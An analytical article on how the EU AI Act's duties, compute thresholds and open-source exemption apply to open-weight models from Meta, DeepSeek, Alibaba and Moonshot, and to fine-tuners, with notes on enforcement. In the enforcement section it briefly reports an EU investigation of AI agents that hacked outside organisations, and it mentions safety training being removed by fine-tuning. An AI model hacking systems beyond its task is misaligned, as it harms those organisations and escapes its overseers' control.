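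Meta kept its promise by releasing Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the open version of Muse Spark 1.2. Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face and several cloud services, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions no regional restriction. But the licence has "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". If the remaining developers must pay or obtain a separate licence, Meta does not meet the Commission's conditions for the exemption.

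Muse Spark Open may also have used too much training compute to qualify for the open-source exemption. It has 816 billion parameters but uses 42 billion per token, so about 40 trillion training tokens would bring it to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In its summary for Muse Spark, Meta reports more than 10 trillion tokens in each of three categories (text, images and video, and audio). If those figures also apply to the open version, the minimum is 30 trillion tokens, or about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding any later training that improved the model. The total could easily exceed the threshold, and Meta would then have to meet the full set of duties whatever its licence allowed.

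## DeepSeek, Qwen and re-uploaded fine-tunes: who must comply, and can the EU enforce it?

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot AI (Kimi) publish some of the most widely used open weights. They upload the weights to Hugging Face under their own names and, unlike Meta with some Llama models, do not exclude Europeans. On the European Commission's reading, this places the models on the EU market if the uploads are part of a commercial activity.

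### Business in Europe

Alibaba's commercial activity is the easiest to show. Its cloud division has data centres in Frankfurt and sells access to Qwen through an API, so releasing the weights for free promotes a paid service. *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that the German engineering group Siemens is working with Alibaba Cloud to build Qwen into its product-design software.

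DeepSeek and Moonshot also sell API access to models they give away. But in January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's data-protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European legislation did not apply to it. The authority still ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The same defence would be weak under the AI Act, which does not require the commercial activity to take place in Europe.

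Having European users is weaker evidence than it seems that DeepSeek has placed its models on the EU market. Huxiu describes an Estonian company, Floxy, that cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. A company like that may run the weights on its own machines or pay another host to run them, and in either case DeepSeek earns nothing from it.

### Estimating the training compute

The table uses the developers' published parameter and token counts. The last column estimates training compute with the Commission's rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token, about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects the model.

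| Model | Weights released | Licence | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek's own; MIT for the March 2025 version | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Modified MIT | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
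| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Modified MIT | 32 billion | About 30.5 trillion, including K2's | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | MIT | 49 billion | More than 32 trillion | At least 9.4 × 10^24 |

All five are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network to process each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. The European Commission offers its formula for models that use every parameter. Inserting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold for presumed systemic risk. Counting only the 37 billion active parameters is better because the threshold concerns computation, and the inactive parameters don't add any.

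The Commission's other method, based on hardware, also puts DeepSeek-V3 below the threshold. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The Commission's worked example uses a chip with the same peak speed, 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes 50% utilisation. Those figures give about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, which is higher than the first estimate but only half the threshold.

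Huxiu equates the 10^25 FLOP threshold with roughly 70 billion parameters, but the Act has no such rule. A model that used 70 billion parameters for every token would reach the threshold only after training on about 24 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the difficult case. It would cross the threshold at 34 trillion training tokens, and DeepSeek says only that it used more than 32 trillion. The estimate of 9.4 × 10^24 also leaves out training after the main run and the generation of any private synthetic data, both of which the Commission counts. Providers may estimate their compute with a 30% margin of error, which is far wider than the gap between this estimate and the threshold. DeepSeek would need its internal records to show whether the model crosses the threshold.

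Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which Alibaba released in February 2026 under Apache 2.0, is probably well below the training-compute threshold. With 17 billion active parameters, it would have to be trained on about 98 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

The European Commission lists the parameters and training tokens of several small models without naming them. Three match Alibaba's figures for Qwen models, and all three exceed 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The smallest of these has 600 million parameters and could run on a phone, but the Commission would still presume it is a general-purpose model.

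### What the three companies owe

The MIT and Apache licences meet the Commission's conditions for the open-source exemption. Moonshot's modified MIT licence adds only the requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the name of the Kimi model. Unlike Llama's user threshold, this term requires only attribution, so the licence probably qualifies.

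If the uploads count as placing the models on the EU market, each company must therefore have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary for its models below the systemic-risk threshold. It does not have to provide the technical documentation or appoint an authorised representative for those models. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro is above the threshold, DeepSeek must do both for that model and meet the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

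The same would follow if the Commission designated one of the other models. One criterion for designation is reach, which the Act presumes once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. People who download weights do not register as users, so this presumption is easier to apply to a model offered through an API.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have until August 2027 to comply for V3, Qwen3 and K2, which they released before 2 August 2025. The duties have applied to V4-Pro since its release. The deadline for Kimi K2.5 is less clear. Moonshot started from K2's base model and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens, almost as many as in K2's original training. If this counts as further development of K2, the 2027 deadline applies to both models. If it counts as a new large pre-training run, Moonshot has owed the summary for K2.5 since January 2026.

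The technical reports for V3, Qwen3 and K2 describe the training data only in general terms and do not follow the Commission's template for the summary. Outsiders cannot judge the developers' copyright policies this way, because the Act does not require their publication. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) reports that 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic information about their training data. The paper treats the low disclosure rate as a failure to meet the Act's definition of open source, but the exemption does not depend on disclosing data. The rate does suggest that many developers will breach the separate duty to publish a training-data summary, unless they publish one before their deadlines.

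### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Thousands of people download these models, train them further and upload the results. The European Commission calls these people downstream modifiers. A modifier becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change.

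For DeepSeek-V3, a third of the original training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier who trained the whole model further would reach this after about 4.9 trillion tokens. The computing would cost about $1.5 million, assuming each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 operations per second and costs $2 an hour. A more typical project might use one billion tokens, which would take about 0.007% of the original compute.

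In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3, to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, and uploaded the result as R1 1776. It used about 40,000 prompts, which would have needed a tiny fraction of the original compute. So under the Commission's indicator Perplexity did not become a provider, although it is a commercial company and published the model under its own name.

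Some companies do exceed a third. Lee Robinson of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the compute behind its Composer 2 model came from Kimi K2.5, the open model it was built on. Cursor's own training would have used about three times K2.5's compute, or nine times the Commission's threshold. By the estimate for K2.5 above, the total would be about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a presumption of systemic risk. A brief public remark is weak evidence for such a calculation, but it suggests that the rule is already more than a precaution for the future.

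When a modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. If DeepSeek had kept V3's training figures secret, a modifier could have crossed the lower threshold after 150 billion tokens instead of 4.9 trillion. Modifiers therefore have a strong reason to prefer developers that publish their figures.

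A modifier who becomes a provider must document only the modification. The copyright policy and training-data summary cover only the added data, so a French company that fine-tunes V3 does not have to work out what data DeepSeek used. The modifier may also claim the open-source exemption. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must also meet the extra duties for such models.

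The main objection is that compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and used roughly 0.0004% of the compute that went into the original model. The fine-tuned model solved 15 of 30 problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 8 for the standard version. Other researchers have removed a model's safety training with a handful of examples.

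The Commission can answer that compute is only an indicator, and that the test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's capabilities. Under that test, a modification that uses little compute could make someone a provider. But a hobbyist can estimate compute much more easily than a change in systemic risk, so applying the test strictly would remove the certainty that the one-third rule offers. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the compute indicator and says its approach may change.

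For models with systemic risk, the original provider's duties fill part of this gap. The Commission makes those who substantially modify a model responsible because the original provider cannot foresee the effects of such changes. This implies that the original provider should consider the effects of smaller, more predictable changes, including the removal of safeguards. A developer of a model below the threshold has no duty to assess systemic risks, so nobody has to assess them for DeepSeek-V3.

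### Copies and compressed versions

Someone who re-uploads DeepSeek-V3 unchanged does not become its provider, because they did not develop the model and DeepSeek had already made it available in the EU.

Most compressed versions lead to the same result. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file to about a quarter. It requires little or no training, so it uses far less than one third of the compute used to train the original model. The compressed model usually performs slightly worse than the original, so a significant gain in capability is unlikely.

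Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. DeepSeek used R1's answers to fine-tune several Qwen and Llama models, then uploaded them under names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. That makes DeepSeek the downstream modifier of those models, so the compute it used to modify each one is compared with the compute used to train the original Qwen or Llama model, not R1.

Suppose a developer publishes its weights only on ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese repository, and a stranger copies them to Hugging Face. On the Commission's reading, if Europeans could already download the files from ModelScope, the developer had already placed the model on the EU market, and the copy doesn't change that.

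It is harder to say who must comply if the original site blocked Europeans or the weights leaked. Neither the developer nor the stranger who uploaded the model fits the Act's definition of a provider, because the developer did not supply it to the EU and the stranger did not develop it. Putting a new name on the files does not make the stranger a provider, because the Act's rebranding rule covers high-risk AI systems, not models. The model may therefore have no provider until a business builds it into a product for the EU, which would trigger the Commission's integration rule.

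### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to a Commission spokesman cited in Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission has not named the recipients, but Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them. The Asian recipients could be Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and there is no official confirmation that DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot received a request.

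One of them may have, given how the Commission chose the recipients. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission sent the copyright questions to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal enquiries. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can issue another, and the company then risks a fine if it fails to reply.

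Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft and monitor use after release. These questions suit closed models better, because anyone can download open weights without stealing them, and the developer cannot see what people do with the copies. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says providers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

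The Commission's later action has mostly concerned American companies with closed models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details.

It has also paid attention to Chinese models. MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* cites an internal document showing that the AI Office was closely monitoring DeepSeek over government surveillance, military uses and misuse. Chang (2026) reports in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* that the EU is testing Chinese models as part of its cybersecurity work. Neither the monitoring nor the testing is a finding that a company broke the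 Act.

Staffing limits what the AI Office can do. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Open weights make part of the work easier, because the unit can download and test a model without the developer's help. It can also count the model's parameters but not its training tokens, so the weights alone could not show whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds the compute threshold. An open letter that Uuk summarises asks the EU to build the capacity to check such compute claims.

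### What an order or a fine could achieve

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

For open weights, a restriction could require DeepSeek to block downloads from the EU, and a withdrawal could require it to remove its Hugging Face page. Both would reduce new downloads. A recall would achieve much less, because DeepSeek cannot delete a file from an engineer's computer in Lyon or from the pages of people who uploaded copies. These powers apply to providers, so an order to DeepSeek would not require the engineer to stop using the model.

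Collecting a fine would also be difficult. Under the EU treaties, national courts can enforce a Commission fine against a company's assets in the member states, such as bank accounts or money that customers owe it. Courts elsewhere generally do not collect foreign regulatory fines. Cerqueira Da Costa points to Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company that has not paid about €100 million in fines from five European regulators.

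He argues that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are similarly out of reach because their developers have no European assets or revenue to lose and no control over published copies. This is wrong about Qwen, whose developer, Alibaba, has data centres in Germany and owns AliExpress, an online marketplace that the Commission already supervises under another law. The whole group's revenue was about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, so the maximum fine would be about $4 billion if the Commission could base it on that figure.

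The argument is stronger for DeepSeek and Moonshot, though both could lose European customers for their paid services. Businesses that build products on a model need to know whether its developer complies, and large ones often require evidence before they buy. They can also report a developer through a channel the AI Office has opened for them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Tencent's training-data summary for Hy3 suggests at least one Chinese developer already thinks compliance is worth the effort.

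The authorities could also turn to the companies that distribute the models. Hugging Face has an office in Paris, and many cloud companies that offer DeepSeek's models have European customers and assets. These companies are not the models' providers, so the Commission cannot fine them for DeepSeek's missing paperwork. But under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, a host that learns of illegal content and leaves it online can lose its protection from liability. Berlin's data-protection authority tried this approach in June 2025, when it reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

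No one has tested whether weights count as illegal content because their developer failed to publish a summary. A repository might remove them anyway to avoid a dispute, and most European developers would then lose the easiest way to get the model. A determined user could still download it from ModelScope.
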